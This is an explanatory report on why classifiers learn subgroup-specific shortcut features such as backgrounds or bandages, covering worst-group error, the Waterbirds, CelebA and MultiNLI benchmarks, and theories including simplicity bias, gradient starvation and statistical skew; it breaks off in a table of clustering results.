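# Why classifiers learn subgroup-specific shortcut features, and why few minority examples hurt accuracy even when group labels are known

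## What are subgroups, shortcut features and worst-group error?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. It learns to do this from examples that people have labelled. Researchers usually judge it by its accuracy over all test examples, but this accuracy can be high even when the classifier fails on a recognisable part of one class.

Skin cancer classification provides a simple example. Researchers train networks to separate benign from malignant lesions using a public archive of photographs kept by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images. About half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did, and an ordinary network trained on them learned to treat the patch as a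 sign that a lesion was benign. *Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes the patches as bandages and notes that classifiers do better on benign lesions with a bandage than on those without. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) identifies them as colour calibration charts and counts them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images. Neither bandages nor charts have any bearing on whether the tissue is cancerous, but a classifier that relies on them can miss a melanoma photographed beside one. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, their classifier switched to "benign" on most of the images it had previously classified correctly.

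### Groups and features

The class is the label the classifier must predict, here benign or malignant. An attribute is a second property of each image, here whether a bandage is visible. A group, or subgroup, is the set of examples that share both a class and an attribute value. An input *x* with label *y* and attribute *a* belongs to group *g* = (*y*, *a*), so two classes and two attribute values make four groups. The ISIC archive has no malignant lesions with a bandage, so it covers only three of these groups, and no training image contradicts the rule "bandage means benign". In most datasets that researchers study, the group that contradicts such a rule exists but is small. A minority group is a group with few training examples, usually one in which the common link between attribute and class is reversed.

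A feature is any property of the input that a classifier can compute. Core features are those that predict the label in every group. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) uses the example of handwritten digits printed in colour, where the shape of the digit stays the same for its class in training and test data but the colour does not. Goel and colleagues call a property subgroup-specific if it differs between groups of the same class, as the bandage does between two kinds of benign image.

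A shortcut feature is a subgroup-specific feature that the classifier uses as evidence for the class. Counting examples in the data is enough to establish that a feature is subgroup-specific, but finding out whether it is a shortcut requires testing the trained model, for example by adding the bandage to an image and checking whether the output changes.

Many papers call shortcut features "spurious features". *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists other names for the problem, including dataset bias and simplicity bias. Its formal definition calls the spurious attribute "non-predictive" of the label, which is a little awkward because the attribute may predict the label very well in the training set. The term presumably means that the link need not hold in data from elsewhere. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*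 (2020) has a cleaner version for simulated data. It generates the core features from the label *y* and the spurious features from the spurious attribute *a*, so the spurious features carry information about the label only to the extent that *a* and *y* are correlated.

### Average error and worst-group error

Let *f*(*x*) be the class that the classifier predicts, let *P_g* be the distribution of examples in group *g*, and let *p_g* be that group's share of all examples. The error in one group is the probability of a wrong answer there:

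$$\mathrm{Err}_g(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[f(x)\neq y\right]$$

Average error weights the groups by their shares, and worst-group error takes the largest value without any weights:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{avg}}(f)=\sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Err}_g(f),\qquad \mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(f)=\max_g \mathrm{Err}_g(f)$$

Worst-group accuracy is one minus worst-group error. If a group makes up 1% of the data, misclassifying every member adds only one percentage point to the average error. Goel and colleagues also report a subgroup performance gap, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups within a class, which excludes differences between classes.

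### Three standard datasets

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from three datasets that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up with explicit groups in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still reports on all three.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other birds as landbirds. Water backgrounds show ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The class is the type of bird and the attribute is the background.

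CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The class is whether the person has blond hair, the attribute is gender, and the smallest group is blond men.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier must tell whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral class). The people who wrote the hypotheses often created contradictions by adding a negation, so the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives an example of negation without contradiction, in which the premise is that the postal service cost about $36 in 1988 and the hypothesis is that it cost citizens almost nothing. The premise entails the hypothesis, but a classifier that relies on the word "nothing" will label the pair a contradiction.

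*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) lists the four Waterbirds group sizes. The CelebA counts below come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) and the MultiNLI counts from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024).

| Dataset (training examples) | Group | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
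| | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA (162,770) | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond, man | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 5.4% |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% |
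| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 0.7% |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 1.0% |

The meaning of "minority" varies. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* uses it for the smaller group within each class, so the 66,874 men who are not blond count as a minority, although few people would expect a classifier to fail on them for lack of data.

### What the background alone achieves

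Suppose a classifier predicts "landbird" for every land background and "waterbird" for every water background, regardless of the bird. On the Waterbirds training set, it is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95.0%. It misclassifies the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land. These 240 images make up both minority groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would have an average accuracy only five points higher.

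Real networks fall between these two extremes. Kumar trained a network in the standard way and measured test accuracy of 99.7% for landbirds on land, 93.6% for waterbirds on water, 77.8% for landbirds on water and 57.3% for waterbirds on land. These figures come from a single training run, so the decimals are unreliable, but the pattern is typical. A network that used only the background would score near zero on the last two groups, so this one also learned something about the birds.

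Kumar's overall accuracy is 85.8%, while Sagawa and colleagues report 97.3% for standard training on the same benchmark. Most of the difference comes from how the average weights the groups. The Waterbirds test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups have enough images to measure. A plain average over the test set therefore gives those groups far more weight than they have in training. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Applying the same weights to Kumar's four group accuracies gives 97.0%.

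Waterbirds is the extreme case of the three datasets. In CelebA, only 24.2% of the women are blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. This guess is right 85.1% of the time, the same as the best guess made without knowing the gender. Gender is still informative, since only 2.0% of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of the hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions, but only about 7% of hypotheses contain such a word. The best rule based on negation alone is right 38.1% of the time, against 33.4% for always giving the most common answer. So the shortcut cannot account for high average accuracy on these two datasets. The network combines it with other evidence, and it causes errors when that other evidence is weak.

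### How the classifier learns, and what the group labels are for

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). For each training example one computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the correct class and large when it gives high probability to a wrong one. ERM looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples:

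$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

This formula does not include groups. Each Waterbirds image has a weight of 1/4,795, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the weight.

Most of these models are deep neural networks, which can be divided into two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image *x* into a list of numbers φ(*x*), the network's learned features. The last layer is linear. It gives each class *k* a score, *w_k* · φ(*x*) + *b_k*, where *w_k* is a list of weights and *b_k* is a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) calls the two parts the feature extractor and the classification head. The distinction matters because a network may compute a good core feature in φ(*x*) and still give it too little weight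 in the last layer.

Networks of the usual size are also overparameterized, meaning that they have enough capacity to classify every training example correctly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds until it made no training errors in any group. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. The network classifies all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly but misses many new ones, whereas the background rule in the previous example already fails on the minority images in the training set. The network's generalization gap, the difference between test loss and training loss, is small for the large groups and very large for the smallest.

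A group label records which group an example belongs to. Studies that use group labels assume that training data come as triples (*x*, *y*, *g*), while the model receives only *x* at test time. The group includes the class, so a doctor who could tell the program which group a lesion belongs to would already have the diagnosis. Group labels allow a different training procedure, for instance one that gives rare groups more weight in the loss, though such procedures alone do not reliably raise worst-group accuracy. The person running the evaluation also needs group labels for the test images to compute worst-group error.

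Researchers also use group labels in the validation set, the held-out examples on which they choose settings such as the length of training. The original Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, like the test set, and contains 133 waterbirds on land. The version in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* keeps the skew of the training data and contains 13, so one more mistake changes the measured accuracy for that group by nearly eight percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning to be noisier when the validation set is skewed like this, as it usually is outside benchmarks.

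### Why a group can do badly

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes inherent hardness from dataset imbalance. It defines a task's inherent hardness as the lowest worst-group error that any model could attain. According to the paper, imbalance leads ERM to neglect rare groups because ERM optimizes average performance. The distinction is useful, but imbalance can do harm either by encouraging the model to learn a shortcut or by giving it too few examples of the rare group, and these two problems call for different remedies.

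A shortcut harms a group because the attribute points to the wrong class there. This mismatch matters more than the number of examples. If the number of birds stayed the same but half of each class appeared on each background, the background would no longer predict the class, and using it would not help the classifier.

Having few training examples can lower accuracy on a group even when no shortcut feature affects it. Sohoni and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, after removing 95% of the eights from the data. The eights had no feature like a background or a bandage linking them to the wrong class, but accuracy on the worst digit was 93.9%, compared with roughly 98% overall. Scarcity may not be the only cause, since an eight also looks rather like a three, which belongs to the other class.

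That kind of resemblance makes a group hard to classify, and more data or better weighting may then do little to help. In the ISIC archive, the benign lesions that needed a biopsy for diagnosis are one such group, and clinicians find them difficult too.

Several of these causes can affect the same images. The waterbirds on land have a background that points to the wrong class, and there are only 56 of them. The birds themselves are probably not hard to classify, because the same kinds appear on water in the rest of the dataset. But we can't tell from an accuracy of 57.3% how much of the loss is due to the background and how much to the shortage of examples. To find out, we have to change one while holding the other fixed.

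## Why does training favour a shortcut when a reliable feature is available?

In Waterbirds, the bird in the photograph determines the label, so a classifier could ignore the background without losing accuracy. Networks trained in the standard way use the background anyway. Explanations for this differ mainly in how poor the core feature, here the bird, has to be. One applies only when the core feature is noisy. Others also apply when it is accurate but complicated, or even when it is both accurate and simple.

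### When the core feature is noisy

Suppose that the background matches the class in 95% of training images, and that the best available reading of the bird is right in 90%. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the class, and leave aside that one class may be more common than the other. A cue that is right with probability *q* multiplies the odds of the class it indicates by *q*/(1 − *q*). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each cue adds a fixed number, its log-odds, in favour of one class:

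$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\ln 19\approx 2.9,\qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}=\ln 9\approx 2.2$$

If the background indicates a waterbird but the bird looks like a landbird, the log-odds of "waterbird" are 2.9 − 2.2 = 0.7, a probability of 68%. The predictor with the best average accuracy therefore follows the background whenever the two cues conflict. It gives the same answers as a rule that uses only the background, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. A predictor that followed the bird would be 90% accurate in every group, but its average accuracy would be lower than the 95% from following the background.

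The same holds for the loss that training minimizes, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Its average is 0.33 for the best predictor that uses only the bird, 0.20 for the best that uses only the background, and 0.12 for the best that uses both. The bird helps the third predictor by raising or lowering its confidence, but in this example it never changes the answer.

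In group-balanced data, the background no longer predicts the class, so it adds ln 1 = 0 to the log-odds, and the best predictor relies on the bird in every group.

Some birds are harder to recognise than others. If the background matches the class in 95% of training images, the bird's appearance must favour its own class by more than 19 to 1 to outweigh a conflicting background. A classifier that weighed the evidence this way would get the unmistakable waterbirds on land right and miss the doubtful ones, giving the sort of intermediate accuracy that real networks have on minority groups.

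*Gradient Starvation* (2020) includes an experiment in which the core feature is deliberately noisy. The task, Colored MNIST, is to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so digit shape can give at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data and 80% in the other. If the two parts are the same size, colour provides evidence of about 1.7 in log-odds and shape about 1.1. In the test data, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

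Standard training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data but only 23.7% on the test data, where a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. The best predictor on average would have followed the colour and scored 10% on the test data, so the log-odds can explain most of this failure. They can't explain the training accuracy, which is higher than colour and shape together allow, so the network must have memorized some of the wrong labels.

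More data from the same source or longer training would not remove this cause, because the predictor that uses the shortcut is the best one on average. But it is doubtful how far this applies to the standard benchmarks. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, the best predictor on the training distribution gives the shortcut no weight.

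### Simple features and available features

Even when a perfect core feature exists, the network has to learn it through gradient descent, a long series of small changes to its weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient descent tends to arrive at simple functions of the input, a tendency called simplicity bias. People usually consider this bias helpful because simple functions often generalize well.

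In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets that let them control how simple each feature was. They measured simplicity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to best separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature has one class above zero and the other below, so a single threshold separates them. A 7-slab feature arranges the classes in seven alternating bands, so separating them takes six thresholds.

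Shah and colleagues' first datasets had 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slabs, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with a random draw from that feature's values, which destroyed its link to the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomized the linear feature, but didn't change when they randomized all the slab features at once, even when there were 249 of them. When they removed the linear feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had had enough capacity and examples to learn the slabs.

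In these datasets all the features were equally good, so using only the simplest one did not reduce accuracy on similar data. A more informative experiment made the linear feature noisy, limiting it to at most 95% accuracy, and kept a set of 7-slab features that were always right. A classifier that weighed features by log-odds alone should ignore the noisy one. Instead, six networks of different widths and depths scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and about 50% once Shah and colleagues randomized the noisy feature. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help.

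They also made an image version by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks learned the digit and ignored the vehicle. This is weaker evidence that networks prefer simpler features, because the digit was also the more accurate cue. One of those networks reached only 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

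Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many features of pure noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the linear feature are roughly √*d* times as large as those on the slab feature, where *d* is the number of inputs, and the slab weights have hardly moved from their random starting values. They acknowledge that the simplicity of spurious features in real datasets is a hypothesis. It is hard to check because nobody can count the linear pieces needed to recognise a real feature such as a lake. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they supply a rigorous definition only for networks with one hidden layer.

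In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) draw a broader distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their main experiments, each example has two hidden values, a core value with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut value with a predictivity of at most 0.9. They turn the pair into a list of 100 numbers and multiply the shortcut's contribution by an amplification factor, which makes the shortcut more available without adding information about the label. They define a network's shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1, as how much more it relies on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier for the same data does.

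When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For instance, they were biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 and an amplification of 64, and the bias grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. The effect also appeared in an image network that classified scenes containing a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the larger shape. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which could partly explain why networks use them.

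The theory approximates a very wide network with one hidden layer by its neural tangent kernel, under which the network behaves like a linear model over fixed features. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class mean from zero, which increases with predictivity. With the common ReLU activation, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*μ. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula, amplifying the less predictive feature 1.24 times as much as the other is enough to make the network more sensitive to it. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the proof replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation.

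Hermann and colleagues also resampled Waterbirds so that the bird was 99% predictive, and then varied the predictivity of the background. The bird then contributes 4.6 to the log-odds and should outweigh any less predictive background. But as the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it conflicted with the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. They inferred by elimination that the background must be more available than the bird. To test this directly, they enlarged the birds, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. Each change raised accuracy on the conflicting images.

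Availability is still awkward as an explanation because it can become another name for whatever the network uses. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts the same two definitions but notes that availability is hard to define mathematically and that there is no consensus on what "simple" means. It therefore uses parity tasks, where a feature is the parity of a string of *k* bits and the length of the string sets how available the feature is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability through the neural tangent kernel and finds that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases. On that measure, one cannot vary predictivity while holding availability fixed, as the synthetic experiments try to do.

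### How a shortcut slows the learning of other features

Some explanations describe training itself in more detail. Write the two classes as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and let *f*(*x*) be the network's output, whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin *m* = *y f*(*x*) is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss of one example, and its slope, are

$$\ell(m)=\ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

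If the last layer gives weight *w_j* to feature φ*_j*, then one step of gradient descent with step size η changes that weight by

$$\Delta w_j=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}\;y_i\,\phi_j(x_i)$$

The fraction is the same for every feature *j*. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the margin grows. So once the network classifies an image confidently by its background, that image contributes very little to learning about the bird.

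Take Waterbirds with both cues coded as +1 or −1, and assume that the bird cue is always right. Suppose the network has so far learned only the background and has given it the best weight for a background alone, ln 19 = 2.9. The 4,555 majority images then have a margin of 2.9 and a fraction of 0.05. The 240 minority images have a margin of −2.9 and a fraction of 0.95. The average push on the bird's weight is

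$$0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 0.95=0.095$$

compared with 0.5 at the start of training. The bird now learns at about a fifth of its original speed, and half of the remaining push comes from only 240 images. If the network memorizes those images, that half disappears too. The push never reaches zero while there is still some loss, so this argument makes the core feature slow to learn but does not rule it out.

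*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect and showed that the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* extends the analysis. It describes the trained network by its response *z_j* to each feature *j* and by the strength *s_j* of that feature in the data. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening it reduces the trained network's response to feature 2:

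$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0$$

The paper proves this inequality for a linearized network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), when two features are weakly coupled and the first is stronger. The asterisk marks the end of training, so the theorem describes what the network finally learns, although the intuition behind it is about learning speed.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. This keeps margins from growing very large and the fraction in the gradient from approaching zero. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. The version used on CelebA also pulls the outputs towards a target value and has separate settings for each class. Blond people make up only about 15% of the dataset, so some of the gain may have come from correcting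 class imbalance.

On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling reached 68.4% on the test data, with settings tuned on that same test environment. The paper also tested its networks on images with the digit removed but the colour kept. The standard and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use the colour. The standard network was completely confident in its answers and the decoupled one was not, so the digit's shape, when present, could still change the decoupled network's answer. But the decoupled network's training accuracy was 70.0%, well below what colour alone gives. Spectral decoupling had lowered average training accuracy, so its result doesn't show that standard training failed to find a better average predictor.

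Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the core feature had no noise. Each input had 300 numbers. One was the core feature, which always equalled the label. Another was a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was multiplied by ten. The other 298 were random noise. The model had fewer parameters than examples, and it could have classified every input correctly by putting weight only on the core feature.

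Because the shortcut was multiplied by ten, the first step of gradient descent gave it eight times as much weight as the core feature. Its values were also ten times as large, so it contributed 80 times as much to the output. The model eventually classified all the training examples correctly, but it used the noise inputs to fit those that contradicted the shortcut. On test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model did worse than chance even after 50,000 passes through the training set. Its accuracy was about 90% on examples that agreed with the shortcut and about 30% on the others.

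By then the training loss was around one billionth, and Puli and colleagues do not think slow learning is the real problem. They prove that the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on separable data, relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable feature if the exceptions are few enough and the shortcut's scale is large enough. Longer training would not help in that case. The proof depends on what it takes to memorize a few exceptions, which the report covers later with memorization.

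They propose losses that fall as the margin grows towards a threshold and rise beyond it, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. In their linear task, a classifier with exactly equal margins must use only the core feature if there are more examples than input dimensions. They report that such losses also reduce shortcut use on several vision and language tasks, without shortcut labels in training.

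### Shortcuts when the core feature is perfect and simple

In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut had a head start because of its scale, and the model could use the noise inputs to fit exceptions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether a model would still use a shortcut without such help. They defined a class of easy-to-learn tasks by five conditions:

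- The core features predict the label perfectly.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and test data.
- Within each class, the shortcut is independent of the core features.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training.
- The input presents the core features and the shortcut separately, so the model does not have to disentangle them.

Each condition rules out a known reason for failure. For example, the first excludes the log-odds argument, and the last excludes cases where the model can't use one feature without picking up some of the other.

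The smallest such task has two features of the same scale: a core feature that equals the label, and a shortcut that equals the label with probability *p* and the opposite label otherwise. The data contain only four distinct points, one for each combination of class and shortcut, similar to the four groups in Waterbirds. The max-margin classifier for these points gives the shortcut no weight. Gradient descent eventually converges to this classifier, but it uses the shortcut earlier in training.

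The calculation is short if we use the exponential loss *e*^(−*m*), which behaves much like the logistic loss. Let *w_c* be the weight on the core feature and *w_s* the weight on the shortcut. The margin is *w_c* + *w_s* for majority examples and *w_c* − *w_s* for minority examples, so the average loss is

$$L=p\,e^{-(w_c+w_s)}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_c-w_s)}$$

Under continuous gradient descent from zero, the two margins evolve separately:

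$$w_c+w_s=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w_c-w_s=\ln\bigl(1+2(1-p)t\bigr)$$

Here *t* is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Half the difference between the two expressions gives the shortcut's weight:

$$w_s=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This limit is exactly the weight that the shortcut would get if the core feature did not exist. The shortcut never loses that weight. It becomes less important only because the core weight keeps growing, and the core weight grows with the logarithm of time. For *p* = 0.95 the formulas give these values:

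| Training time *t* | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 3.83 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.47 | 8.38 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.47 | 12.99 | 0.11 |

With a step size of 0.001, a training time of 10,000 means ten million steps. If *p* is 0.5, the shortcut's weight is zero throughout training.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. It comes from the first steps of training, when all examples have about the same loss, so the more numerous majority examples determine the direction in which the shortcut's weight moves. Later gradients are too small to undo the change quickly.

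In the four-point task, the core weight is always larger than the shortcut weight, so the model classifies even the minority points correctly from the beginning. Errors appear when a test example has a weaker core feature or a stronger shortcut than the training examples had. For example, the model misclassifies a minority example with 0.3 of the usual core feature strength at *t* = 100, but classifies it correctly at *t* = 10,000.

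To test whether statistical skew affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues varied only the number of copies of each image. They started with 30,000 images of digits and added a shortcut, an extra channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. Each image had two versions, one where the shortcut matched the class and one where it didn't. These 60,000 images formed the control set. For the skewed set, they duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000 images. Both sets contain the same distinct images, so the minority examples in the skewed set are no more unusual or difficult than those in the control set, and the max-margin classifier is the same for both.

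Networks trained on the skewed set were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut at test time. The same happened with 5,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, where the shortcut was a pattern of coloured lines. A linear classifier was also trained to predict obesity from personal habits, with use of public transport as the shortcut. The shortcut's share of the weights again shrank very slowly, at a rate that depended on the degree of skew.

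But the network trained on the control set of photographs was not completely robust either, although nothing in that set favoured the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn representations. They say that statistical skew and a geometric skew that makes the max-margin classifier itself use the shortcut probably account for all the ways linear models fail on easy-to-learn tasks, but they do not claim this for deep networks.

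### How to tell the explanations apart

Some of these accounts are compatible. The factor of ten in Puli and colleagues' experiment is the same kind of amplification that Hermann and colleagues use to make a feature more available. Amplification increases a feature's gradient and reduces the weight needed to reach a given margin. The gradient and margin arguments therefore describe how availability, a property of the input, gives a feature its advantage.

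Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features, whereas Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model can rely on an amplified shortcut even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. These results probably differ because of the noise inputs. The data in the first case contain only the core feature and the shortcut, so a linear model must use the core feature to fit the exceptions to the shortcut. The data in the second case also contain 298 noise inputs, which the model can use to memorize those exceptions. If this is right, removing the noise inputs should remove most of the shortcut use that remains after long training.

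Training for longer also helps distinguish the explanations. If learning is just slow, reliance on the shortcut should keep falling, roughly in proportion to 1/ln *t*. If the core feature is noisy, or if the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut, reliance should level off. In practice, these cases are hard to tell apart because 1/ln *t* falls so slowly that a network that is still improving looks much like one that has converged.

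Duplicating examples is a cleaner test because it changes the log-odds and the early gradients but not the max-margin classifier. With a noiseless core feature, any effect of duplication must therefore come from the path that training takes. This makes the experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues the best evidence that slow learning matters in neural networks, though it doesn't measure how much of the failure on an ordinary dataset is due to slow learning.

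The success of a remedy is weaker evidence about why training favours a shortcut. Spectral decoupling and the losses of Puli and colleagues come from different theories, but both discourage very large margins, so either theory could explain the improvement.

Balancing the groups removes the shortcut's advantage under the log-odds argument and under statistical skew, but differences in simplicity can still do harm. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can do worse on one group than another in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because that group is more complex for the model. A gap that persists after balancing therefore doesn't prove that the model is still using the old shortcut. Showing that requires examples where the two features predict different labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*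 (2026) defines a feature as a shortcut only relative to another feature, and uses performance on such examples to determine which of the two is the shortcut.

The shortcut in Waterbirds is still hard to attribute to one cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tried two ways of defining the shortcut label in that dataset. A network without pretraining learned one of them faster than the bird label and the other more slowly. The paper's availability measure identified the faster one, but it cannot detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one. The paper also notes that landbirds had become a shortcut because they make up 77% of the training images. The closest to a direct test is still the experiment by Hermann and colleagues, in which larger birds and weaker backgrounds raised accuracy on the conflicting images. The background's predictivity alone cannot explain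 that result. Both slow learning and a max-margin preference can, since a larger bird would produce larger gradients and would also need less weight.

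## What do the learned features contain about subgroups?

A network that classifies Waterbirds images by their background may still have learned to recognise the birds. The learned features φ(*x*) contain a piece of information if some function can recover it from them, but the last layer uses that information only if changing it would change the class scores. For instance, a medical classifier's features might reveal a patient's sex even if its diagnoses did not depend on sex.

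Sohoni and colleagues give a two-feature example in which the features contain enough information to classify all four groups, but ERM weights them badly. In the positive class, the large group is centred at (4, 4) and the small group at (−4, 2). In the negative class, the large group is centred at (−4, −4) and the small group at (4, −2). The sign of the second feature gives the class in every group. But when the small groups are rare enough, ERM with a limit on the size of the weights gives both features almost equal weight, because this gives the lowest loss on the large groups. The centre of the small positive group then gets a score proportional to −4 + 2 = −2 and is classified as negative. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the highest average training loss of any group, instead gives weights proportional to (−1, 4). With these weights, the centres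 of both positive groups score 12.

### How a network separates groups it has no labels for

With two classes, a network's prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, and so only on the position of φ(*x*) along one direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so two groups can differ in 2,047 other directions without affecting the loss. ERM with class labels alone provides no signal to remove these differences. Removing them requires an extra penalty, as in methods that train for invariance to subgroup features.

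Learned features can differ between subgroups for several reasons. A network usually starts from weights learned on other photographs, so it may already respond to lakes and forests. Training then strengthens this response because the background predicts the class. The network may also need different evidence to recognize different groups within a class. For example, the digits from five to nine have little shape in common, so a network that puts them all in one class may still represent them separately.

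Sohoni and colleagues developed a method called GEORGE that uses these differences to recover groups without group labels. They trained an ordinary network and compressed the features that enter its last layer to fewer dimensions. They then clustered the examples of each class separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically and splitting some clusters further to catch small groups. They trained a second network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

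The table shows how well the best-matching cluster captured groups on which the first network did badly. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. The last column gives the share of training runs that produced a cluster at least this good.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
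| Waterbird on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Blond man | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
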